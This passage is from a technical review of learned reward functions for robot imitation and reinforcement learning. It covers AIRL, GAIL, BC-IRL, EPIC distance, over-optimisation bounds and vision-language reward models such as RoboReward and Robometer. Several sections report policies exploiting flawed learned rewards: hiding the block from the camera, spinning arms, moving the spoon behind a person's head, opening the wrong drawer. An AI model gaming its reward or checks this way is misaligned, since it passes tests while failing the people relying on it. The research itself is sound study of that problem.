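| GAIL's policy, reused unchanged | −29.9 | −59 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 316 |

In the maze, the reward defined on states worked almost as well as the true reward. In the ant task, an agent trained on it learned a new gait, crawling on its hind legs, but scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

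Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. When Fu and colleagues tested plain imitation on the simulated cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward. A state-only reward can't penalise effort, for example.

### What a finished discriminator retains

The table includes GAIL's policy rather than its reward because a new agent can learn nothing from the reward once the imitator is perfect. At that point, GAIL's ideal discriminator gives every state and action the same reward. AIRL's ideal discriminator is equally uninformative, but f is still informative because it matches the expert's policy.

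In practice, a GAIL discriminator does not reach this ideal, but by the end of training it may rely mostly on irrelevant features. It may also no longer penalise mistakes that the imitator stopped making long ago, even though a new agent will make them.

AIRL has a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues note that a reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, so they also train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) reports that AIRL's finished rewards can still be poor. In the original maze, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored about −5, as good as a policy trained on the true reward. In the same maze, new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27 when the reward was a function of states and −31 when it was a function of state-action pairs. With the wall moved, these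 scores were −23 and −29, compared with −6.6 for a policy trained on the true reward.

Changed dynamics therefore don't cause most of this failure. The paper suggests that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions AIRL's own policy took, but not on those an untrained policy takes. Its results conflict with the score of −8.8 that Fu and colleagues obtained with a state-only reward, so AIRL's success in this maze probably depends on the details of training. This is consistent with tests by Ovinnikov and colleagues, in which regularisation determined whether AIRL's reward could be used to retrain a walking robot.

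### Little guidance away from the demonstrations

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, attribute poor reward generalisation to the maximum-entropy objective, which raises the reward on expert trajectories relative to others. This is enough for imitation, but the reward can end up high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so an agent that starts somewhere new has no indication of which way to move.

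Their method judges a reward by the policy it produces:

1. Update the policy on the current reward by reinforcement learning.
2. Measure the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's on the demonstrated states.
3. Differentiate this error through the policy update, and adjust the reward to reduce it.

The policy update uses states the agent reached while exploring, so the reward is also trained on states outside the demonstrations. The method requires the expert's actions and a learning algorithm that is differentiable with respect to the reward.

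Szot and colleagues learned rewards from four demonstrations of an agent moving to the centre of a plane from different directions, then used those rewards to train new policies from starting positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. The average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL and 0.53 with AIRL, though AIRL's standard error was 0.78 over three seeds. With three times as much training, the distance with AIRL's reward fell to 0.08. AIRL had therefore put the highest reward close to the right place, but its reward gave so little guidance elsewhere that agents took a long time to learn to reach it.

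In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to reach goals. The demonstrations covered a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the tests used larger cubes. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Side of test cube | BC-IRL's reward | AIRL's reward | AIRL's policy | GAIL's policy | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100 | 96 | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| 0.40 m | 100 | 94 | 57 | 58 | 56 |
| 0.55 m | 76 | 34 | 38 | 37 | 35 |

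Training a new policy on AIRL's reward worked far better than reusing AIRL's policy at 0.40 metres, but no better at 0.55 metres. The comparison favours rewards over policies in one respect, because the reused policies got no further training in the new setting.

These tests, which never changed the arm's dynamics, show that a reward can fail because its training data cover too little, even when shaping causes no problem. Learning a transferable reward requires both adequate coverage and the right choice among the rewards that fit the data.

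### Demonstrations from several environments

Suppose an expert demonstrates the two-action task before and after the swap, going right the first time and left the second. A reward that depends only on the action cannot explain both choices. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) develops this idea for a learner who can observe the expert in any environment the learner chooses. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if their dynamics differ sufficiently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies two experts who share a reward but face different dynamics.

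These exact results assume perfect knowledge of each expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that they can mislead badly when the data are finite. Its example pairs the two-state environment above with a second one in which an action has a tiny effect. In theory, this pair identifies the reward, but the exact opposite of the true reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward loses about 4.8 in return, compared with the return of 10 for staying in the rewarded state forever.

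They therefore measure how different the environments are. Each environment has its own set of shaping changes that leave behaviour the same, and θ is an angle between the two sets. If the experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the task. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. C can be so small that the guarantee is of little practical use, but simulations in a windy grid world showed the expected trend. Rewards learned from experts in a north wind and an east wind transferred better when the winds were stronger, and so more different in their effects. They worked better even in an environment with no wind and relabelled actions. With a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee approximate transfer only to similar dynamics.

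Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it matters which environments the expert works in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first cycle through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. They then repeatedly choose the environment whose demonstrations should add the most information to the earlier ones. After n rounds, the loss across these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption for camera images.

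*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a reward learned in one environment to find a policy in another. The usual procedure estimates the reward first and then treats it as exact when finding the new policy, so errors in the reward carry over into that policy. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together, which removes the main effect of one kind of error in the first stage. With unlimited data, the two procedures give the same answer.

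The joint method requires the user to resolve the ambiguity between possible rewards by fixing an average reward in each state, and the user can choose wrongly. In the two-action example, setting the reward for "left" to zero in every state would select the reward that fails after the swap.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

These recovery results also depend on an assumption about how the expert chooses actions. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods make an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which amounts to assuming that the expert is short-sighted.

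A wrong assumption about the expert can do little harm in the training environment but a lot in a new one. Suppose an expert takes a reward of 1 now instead of a reward of 2 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.70 now, so the choice makes sense. When inferring a reward with a factor of 0.99 instead, the learned reward fits the same choice only if it values the later reward at no more than about 1.1, and it may value it at less than 1. In a new environment where both rewards are one step away, the expert would take the larger one, but an agent trained on the learned reward might take the smaller one.

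Small mistakes of this kind don't necessarily ruin the result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to imperfect experts by adding an error term. Villin and colleagues also add one, which covers cases such as a model that assumes the wrong degree of randomness. Their term is proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal under the assumed model, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove it.

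### Aligning with the task instead of the data

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single best-fitting reward is the wrong goal. They define a task by its set of acceptable policies, and call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. The reward that best fits the data may not be task-aligned.

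Their method, PAGAR, keeps every reward under which the expert does nearly as well as the best policy. A policy's regret under a reward is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. PAGAR looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the whole set:

min over π, max over r:  [best return under r − return of π under r].

One part of Zhou and Li's algorithm searches for the reward that gives the main policy the most regret. A second policy estimates the best possible return, and the main policy trains to reduce the gap between its own return and that estimate. Zhou and Li report better results than standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and on transfer tasks.

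This approach hedges against ambiguity but can't remove it. Suppose the set contains both rewards from the two-action example and the agent trains after the swap. If the agent goes right with probability p, its regret is 1 − p under the reward on actions and p under the reward on states. Choosing left or right with equal probability gives the smallest worst-case regret, 0.5. That is better than always going to the dead end, but the agent would need more information to always choose "left".

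The guarantees also hold only if the set contains task-aligned rewards. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it based on the results, which requires a way to tell whether the policy is succeeding.

### Would a frozen likelihood reward transfer better?

Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula leaves λ log π(a | s), the log-likelihood of the expert's actions multiplied by λ. This is one of the many rewards that explain the expert's behaviour, but it transfers no better than the policy. In the two-action task, a maximum-entropy expert with λ = 1 goes right 73 per cent of the time, so "right" still has the higher score under this reward after the swap.

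An effect model passes this test because it scores outcomes instead of actions. It gives the goal a score of log 0.73 = −0.31 and the dead end −1.31, whichever action leads there. If the dynamics are deterministic and each action leads to a different state, its log-probability equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), the expression that AIRL's f converges to. When the true reward depends only on the state, this expression is that reward plus a shaping term based on the actual next state. In principle, it would transfer to any deterministic environment built from the same transitions.

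In practice, a new environment may require transitions that the expert rarely or never made. In the maze with the moved wall, a step through the old wall's position was impossible in training, so an exact effect model gives it a probability of zero. The expert also had no reason to take the long way round, so a finite set of demonstrations can't show how much worse that route was than standing still. The reward there depends on how the model extrapolates.

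Randomness in the dynamics causes a deeper problem, because an effect model combines the expert's choices with the physics. Suppose the training floor is slippery, and 40 per cent of attempts to go right end in the dead end. The same expert would then try to go right 65 per cent of the time but reach the goal only 39 per cent of the time. A frozen likelihood reward would be higher at the dead end (−0.49) than at the goal (−0.95).

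FORM's second term corrects this on the slippery floor by leading the agent to match the expert's proportions. But on a dry floor, it would still train the agent to reproduce the expert's slips as if they were choices and to reach the goal 39 per cent of the time, whereas the expert would now reach it 73 per cent of the time.

The experiments described so far don't settle how much this matters for real tasks. VIPER succeeded with a new pairing of arm and task, but the arm was familiar. When it failed with a thicker body, the body's appearance had changed as well as its dynamics.

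## Why can a reward model pass its tests and still mislead the policy?

A learned reward can mislead a policy even when the task, the robot and the room stay the same. Researchers usually test a reward on behaviour that resembles its training data. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, and the test data may contain hardly any such behaviour.

### A reward that is right 99 per cent of the time

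Suppose the arm has 1,000 ways of reaching for the red block. For 990 of them, the true returns range evenly from 0 to 100, and the learned reward scores every one correctly. In the other ten, the gripper stops in front of the camera so that the block looks raised. These ten have a true return of 0, but the learned reward gives them 120. In a test on randomly chosen behaviours, the learned reward would be right 99 per cent of the time.

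An optimiser draws n behaviours at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest learned score. Increasing n optimises the learned score more strongly.

| n | Chance of drawing a flawed behaviour | Average learned score | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 51 | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 94 | 82 |
| 100 | 63% | 112 | 36 |
| 500 | 99% | 120 | 1 |

The true return peaks at about n = 10 and then collapses, while the learned score keeps rising. This pattern is over-optimisation, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains more generally that accurate predictions on the training distribution don't guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy produces.

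### When does a small error stay small?

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a bound that fits this example. Start with a set of candidate behaviours that all have equal weight, and let the optimiser shift weight towards those with high scores. Then

|gain in learned score − gain in true return| ≤ σ × s.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward's error over the original candidates, and s is the standard deviation of w, the factor by which a candidate's weight has changed. So s measures how far the optimiser has moved.

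In the example, the error is 120 for ten behaviours and 0 for the rest, which makes σ about 11.9. If the optimiser puts all its weight on the ten flawed behaviours, s is about 9.9 and the bound is 119. The learned score rises by 69 and the true return falls by 50, so the gap between them grows by 119. This equals the bound, so no smaller bound would hold in general. Spreading the weight over the better half of the candidates would give an s of only 1, and the same error could do much less damage.

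*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves a similar guarantee for reinforcement learning. The regret under the true reward from optimising the learned one is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards on a set of test transitions. It ranges from 0, for rewards that favour the same policies under any dynamics, to 1, for opposite rewards. K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy for either reward can make a transition more common than it is in the test data.

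Suppose a policy takes a transition half the time at some step, but only one in 10,000 test transitions is of that kind. K is then at least 5,000. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the distance D by at least 8 million times the size of the reward, so even a tiny D gives no useful guarantee. If the transition is missing from the test data, no finite K exists and there is no guarantee. If the test data covers the policy's transitions well, however, the bound holds even in environments with new dynamics.

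A small error therefore bounds regret only if the test data cover what the optimised policies will do. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. A large error doesn't always cause regret either. If actions have no effect, for example, every policy earns the same return under any reward.

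### Harder search on a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose measured over-optimisation in simulated robots that plan by search. At each step, the planner takes a cloned policy's plan, generates 256 noisy variations and executes an average weighted towards the highest-scoring ones. The reward is learned from pairs of clips, each labelled with which clip is better.

In a task where an arm opens a drawer, the cloned policy alone earned a true return of 898. Hard search raised this to 1,090 when it used the true reward, but lowered it to 504 when it used a reward learned from 500 synthetic labels. A reward learned from 300 human labels had the highest held-out accuracy of any trained in the study, 97 per cent, but hard search with it lowered the return to 216 and left the drawer shut in all 20 runs.

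The cause seems to be that the person could not tell apart the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer, even though the remaining pairs were ordered correctly. The planner chooses between variations on one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that a person finds hardest to label. Held-out accuracy is a poor measure of how well the reward model makes those comparisons.

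Search did not always do harm. On a task that involved opening a window, harder search helped with every number of labels they tried.

### High accuracy and poor policies on three tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the same problem with reinforcement learning. They produced good and bad trajectories by mixing different amounts of random action into an expert's behaviour, then used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. The learned reward r has to predict these labels through

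P(B is better than A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) is the sum of rewards along trajectory A. The table shows results with 52,326 comparisons. Accuracy is on comparisons between trajectories outside the training set, and success is that of policies trained on each reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
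| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the successful policy trained on the true reward, so weak reinforcement learning can't explain the failures. For feeding, the scores were 277 and 124.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy reached speeds far beyond any in those data. In the feeding task, nearly all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore increased as the spoon moved backwards and kept increasing after it passed the mouth, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

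### What makes the problem worse

Tien and colleagues then varied four factors separately.

Distractors are inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as the reaching arm's joint angles and speeds. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors in the reward's inputs, and removing them all improved it drastically. In the scratching task, removing them reduced a measure of the distance between the policy's behaviour and the reward's training data from 18.7 to 8.6. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task because the misleading feature there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, is relevant to the task.

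Larger reward networks did not reliably produce better policies. In one comparison, a larger network brought the learned reward closer to the true reward on the reward's training data (EPIC distance fell from 0.233 to 0.210) but moved it further away on the states the policy visited (EPIC distance rose from 0.598 to 0.707).

When a simulated labeller chose the worse trajectory in just under 3 per cent of pairs, the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. In the feeding task, this label noise reduced the learned reward's distance from the true reward from 0.165 to 0.136 on the training data, but increased it from 0.130 to 0.164 on the states the policy visited.

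**Partial observation.** Removing information about the food from the learned reward's inputs in the feeding task cut success from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward without that information still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so only the reward needed it. In this case the problem did show up in the distance on the training data, which was 0.684, compared with 0.165 under full observation.

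Two remedies failed. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. When comparisons from the latest policy were added over 50 rounds, test error stayed low but the policy still performed poorly. Bakshi and Bose had more success when they spent half of a 500-label budget on new labels for the planner's own trajectories. The return on the drawer task under hard search rose from 504 to 834. A few hundred well-chosen labels may have been enough because their planner always starts from a cloned policy, which limits how far it can stray.

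### What carries over to demonstrations

Demonstrations, like comparisons, don't show which features are irrelevant, so distractors should cause the same problems. Hidden information should too, because a discriminator that doesn't observe the food can't distinguish an expert who delivers it from an imitator who spills it. Label noise has no exact counterpart, though GAIL does something similar when it labels the imitator's successful episodes as negative examples.

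Coverage is probably a bigger problem with demonstrations than with comparisons. Tien and colleagues' comparisons included a lot of random behaviour, whereas expert demonstrations contain hardly any failures. In the maze where new policies trained on AIRL's frozen state-only reward scored −27, those trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.6, almost as good as with the true reward.

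In adversarial imitation, if the imitator finds a behaviour that gets too much reward, that behaviour soon becomes common in its data, and the discriminator learns to score it lower. FORM's model of the imitator has a similar effect, because a transition gets less reward as it becomes more common. A fixed reward, such as VIPER's frozen video model or a discriminator frozen for reuse, has no such correction.

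### When rising success hides a growing failure

Two common checks on a reward model are whether it separates successes from failures and whether the policy's success rate rises during training. Luo and colleagues found a failure that both checks miss. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, with rewards from Robometer, a pretrained model that scores robot videos against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the arm failed its task and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's signal of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points.

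Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. The figure was 54 per cent for wrong-drawer failures alone, barely better than chance. These made up only about 17 per cent of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. In most other failures the arm achieved very little, and Robometer gave those low scores.

The effect on training follows from a standard formula. If a penalty with weight β keeps the new policy close to the old one, the best new policy gives each behaviour a probability proportional to

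old probability × exp(reward / β).

With a strong penalty, an outcome therefore becomes more common whenever its average reward exceeds the average over all the policy's behaviour. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all episodes together, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common, while low-scoring failures became less common.

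This gives a check that needs no training. Researchers can run the initial policy, label its failures by type, and see whether any harmful type scores above the behaviour it could replace. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's main training studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them in advance. The policies also behaved this way on a real robot arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 24 per cent after training with Robometer and 10 per cent after training with the completion signal. The check can only find types of failure that the initial policy already produces and that someone thinks to label.

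### What each test misses

Held-out demonstrations can reveal memorisation, as they did for Żołna and colleagues, but not a spurious feature that all demonstrations share, such as the colour of the expert's gripper. The likelihood of expert data is also an unreliable guide, since FORM's likelihoods poorly predicted how well an imitator would perform.

Researchers who know the true reward can check how well the learned reward ranks trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) recommends this check over training policies, which takes a lot of computation and tests only the highest-scoring behaviour. But the check has to cover the trajectories that the optimiser will compare, because a test on other data can make the reward look better or worse than it is. Bakshi and Bose found that one drawer reward had a held-out accuracy of 88 per cent but a correlation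 of only 0.07 with true return on the planner's candidates. For a hopping robot, the reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.08 per step on the labelled data but 0.66 on the candidates.

Correlating the returns of whole episodes has another weakness. Potential shaping adds a number that depends on the starting state, so two rewards that favour the same policies can look different if episodes start in different places. EPIC avoids this by first removing the shaping. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

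R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the potential of s′, the first term rises and the second falls by the same amount. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the test transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

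*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also describes a reward designed to differ from the true reward in a way EPIC would miss. The two match everywhere in the maze except near one rarely visited spot, where the designed reward is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and 0.00005 on expert behaviour, yet policies trained on it scored −30. Only a mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the difference, with a distance of 0.397. EPIC's formula also averages over combinations of states that never follow each other in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can give inaccurate values for these combinations because they lie outside its training data.

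The most direct test of a learned reward is to freeze it and train a new policy on it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did this with rewards learned from comparisons for the simulated cheetah. The more they trained the original policy during reward learning, the better it became, but the worse new policies did when trained on the finished reward. They suggest that a skilled policy fills the data with good behaviour, so the reward model learns little about how an unskilled policy should improve. In a small world with two rooms, single reward networks gave some unvisited states very high rewards, and many new policies did much worse than the original. Averaging five networks lowered these mistaken rewards, and every new policy did at least as well as the original.

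Training a new policy on the learned reward can also give a false pass. Suppose the true order of three states, from best to worst, is A, B, C, but the learned order is A, C, B. The new policy will correctly go to A, and the mistake will show only if A becomes unreachable. The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on corrected rewards and got near-optimal results in three environments, but in one of them, a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse with much longer training. If a policy fails, the learning algorithm may be at fault instead of the reward. Comparing scores under the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did, can distinguish these cases.

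Inspecting the reward directly can reveal mistakes that none of these tests trigger. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) did this by mapping which inputs most affect the reward's output. In a simple grid world, it found that a learned reward closely matched the true one on familiar transitions but computed something different. The learned reward still produced a good policy in one altered world, but in another it would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

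### Benchmarks that change one thing at a time

Many standard tasks hardly test generalisation. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) recorded one successful episode of a task where a car must climb a hill, then replayed the same actions from 100 other starting positions. The average score was −104.9, well above the −110 needed to solve the task.

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of tasks in which a small robot pushes coloured blocks around. All demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement, and each test changes one aspect of it. The table shows average scores across tasks after training on 10 demonstrations per task. A perfect score is 1.

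| Change | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Small movements of objects | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

On average, GAIL did better than cloning in every test except the one with new colours. Results varied widely between tasks, so this is only weak evidence that GAIL relied more on colour. Without image augmentation, GAIL's score fell to 0.44 even when the task was unchanged.

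Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, which generates separate sets of mazes for training, validation and testing. On five-by-five mazes, GAIL reached the goal in 61 per cent of training mazes, 9 per cent of validation mazes and 3 per cent of test mazes. Cloning reached it in 37, 6 and 2 per cent. But with a stronger network and ten times as much training, cloning succeeded in 100, 56 and 53 per cent, so the first figures partly reflect weak training.

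Both sets of results measure the performance of trained policies, not the quality of the learned rewards. In Labyrinth, GAIL's policy was trained only in the training mazes. Its score of 3 per cent could mean that the policy doesn't generalise to new mazes, that the discriminator rewards the wrong things, or both. To separate these causes, someone would have to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it in each test maze, as Fu and colleagues did when they moved the wall.

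## Do large reward models trained on broad data generalise better?

Most of the rewards described so far are learned from demonstrations of one task, often recorded in one room. Broader data offer another way to break a spurious association. If the training videos show many robots, rooms and camera angles, the colour of one gripper no longer predicts success. But variety helps only with features that vary independently of success. In recordings of successful tasks, for example, progress and elapsed time rise together no matter how many robots the data cover.

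### How a vision-language model learns to score videos

A vision-language model is a large network, pretrained on images and text, that produces text in response to pictures and a written question. To turn one into a reward model, researchers train it further on robot videos, each paired with an instruction and a score. Few of these videos show failures, because most robot datasets consist almost entirely of successful demonstrations.

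In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create examples of failure from videos of successful robot episodes. They score each episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). One method changes the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot scores 5 with its true instruction and 1 with "clean the pot on the stove". The other method cuts the video short but leaves the instruction unchanged. They also add real attempts from RoboArena, a collection in which people scored robot policies. They then fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples.

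Changing the instruction addresses the problem of the recoloured gripper because the same video now appears with both high and low scores, which makes the gripper's colour a poor predictor of the score. A GAIL discriminator never gets such examples, because all of the imitator's images carry the same label. The reward model could still rely on an irrelevant cue in the text, since a language model writes the false instructions and people wrote most of the true ones. Lee and colleagues correct the spelling and grammar of the instructions first, which removes the most obvious difference.

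*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses over a million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot to train a reward model, one of those that Luo and colleagues found rewarding the wrong drawer. The model is trained to predict progress and the probability of success at each frame, and which of two videos does the task better. Failed attempts need no progress label, because the model only has to rank the successful video above the failed one.

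For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the progress target is t/T, the share of time elapsed. A network could fit this target by tracking elapsed time alone, so the training includes several safeguards. Some videos run partly backwards, with falling targets. The target is zero when the instruction belongs to a different video. Every input has eight frames, so the network can't use length as a sign of quality. Half of the video pairs that show different tasks come from the same dataset, which makes a dataset's general look less useful as a clue.

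*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller model, also uses reversed video. It learns a reward from a small set of demonstrations with instructions, then uses that reward to train policies on new tasks without new demonstrations. The network receives a position marker only for the first frame, so that it can't use time as a measure of progress (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*). On unseen tasks, ReWiND's reward did up to 2.4 times better than the baselines on measures of generalisation.

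### New tasks, robots and cameras

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 human-checked examples whose task descriptions did not appear in training. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale. Its base model had an error of 0.89 before the extra training, and GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model tested, had an error of 0.69. RoboReward's error varied widely, however, and was 1.39 on one two-armed robot. The test examples come from the same source datasets as the training examples, so they mainly test new instructions rather than new robots.

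Adding manufactured failures broadened the training data and reduced the smaller model's average error from 1.45 to 0.85, but hardly changed its error on RoboArena (0.80 without them and 0.81 with them). The real failures in the training data all came from one robot platform, and the model did not learn from them to recognise failure on other platforms.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues made a harder test with new videos from three universities. The scenes were new, the camera angles varied, and some of the robots did not appear in Robometer's training data. They measured value order correlation (VOC), which is the correlation between a model's score and elapsed time in successful videos, and Kendall's τ, which compares attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

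| Model | Training data | VOC | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion | RoboReward's | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND's architecture | Robometer's | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robometer, progress only | Robometer's, no failures | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, progress and preferences | Robometer's, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, complete | Robometer's | 0.94 | 0.64 |

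ReWiND's architecture, which lacks a pretrained vision-language backbone, ranked attempts no better than chance even after training on a million videos. The kind of supervision also mattered. Training on both comparisons and failed attempts raised τ from 0.31 to 0.64 but barely changed VOC, so a model can track progress in successful videos very well and still be poor at separating success from failure.

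Robometer's lead also depends on the type of shift. *RoboValue* (2026) reports a VOC of 87 out of 100 for Robometer on new robot bodies, against 80 for the larger RoboReward model. In new environments, RoboReward scored slightly higher, at 83 against 81.

A change of camera can alter a reward even when the robot does the same thing. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) scored the same simulated episodes from a second camera. ReWiND's reward changed by 18.5 per cent, and the reward from DiTaR, the paper's own method, changed by 3.2 per cent. In an example where the camera zoomed, the reward from VIPER's video model fell across much of the episode, while the entropy-based Diffusion Reward rose.

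The most practical test is to train a robot with the reward. Lee and colleagues did this on a real arm, with two tasks in settings that were not in RoboReward's training data. The table shows the percentage of successes over 20 trials.

| Task | Before training | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as reward | RoboReward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a toy monkey | 5 | 10 | 50 | 75 |
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 45 | 80 | 90 |

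In a similar experiment by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 85 per cent, while training with RoboReward reached 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70 per cent and RoboReward stayed at 20. They observed that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode too soon and reinforced the mistake.

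Unlike GAIL and FORM, broadly trained rewards can therefore work without any demonstrations of the new task. Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. The models they compared were at different stages of training and varied a lot in overall quality, so the correlation is little help in predicting how a policy will do when a generally accurate model has one error that the policy can exploit.

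### Time, motion and the wrong object

Liang, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,117 videos of learned policies on real robots to separate task completion from the signs that usually accompany it. In some videos, the robot makes the right movements without effect, such as sweeping a rag across a table while the stain remains. In others, it puts an object in the wrong place or undoes its earlier progress. People marked when the state of the task improved or got worse, and 27 evaluators had to identify the direction of each change.

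| Evaluator | Rises recognised | Falls recognised | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 26% | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| RynnValue, 4 billion | 68% | 51% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given pairs of frames | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the sequence | 60% | 24% | 74% |

The figures imply that about 90 per cent of the changes were rises. Always answering "rising" would therefore be right more often than any of the 27 evaluators, though it would miss every fall. RoboReward does badly partly because its five grades are too coarse for small changes and because it was trained to grade whole episodes. It did well at grading whole episodes, as the tenth of attempts it ranked highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. Scores for finished episodes are thus more trustworthy than scores for single steps.

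General-purpose models also detected when a robot dropped an object much more often than when it put one in the wrong place. Robometer was among the specialised models that responded most to wrong placements, but none detected more than half of them. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that step-by-step scores track apparent progress more closely than they track the instruction. Most evaluators that compared pairs of frames reported progress even when the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, and none had a way to report that the view was insufficient.

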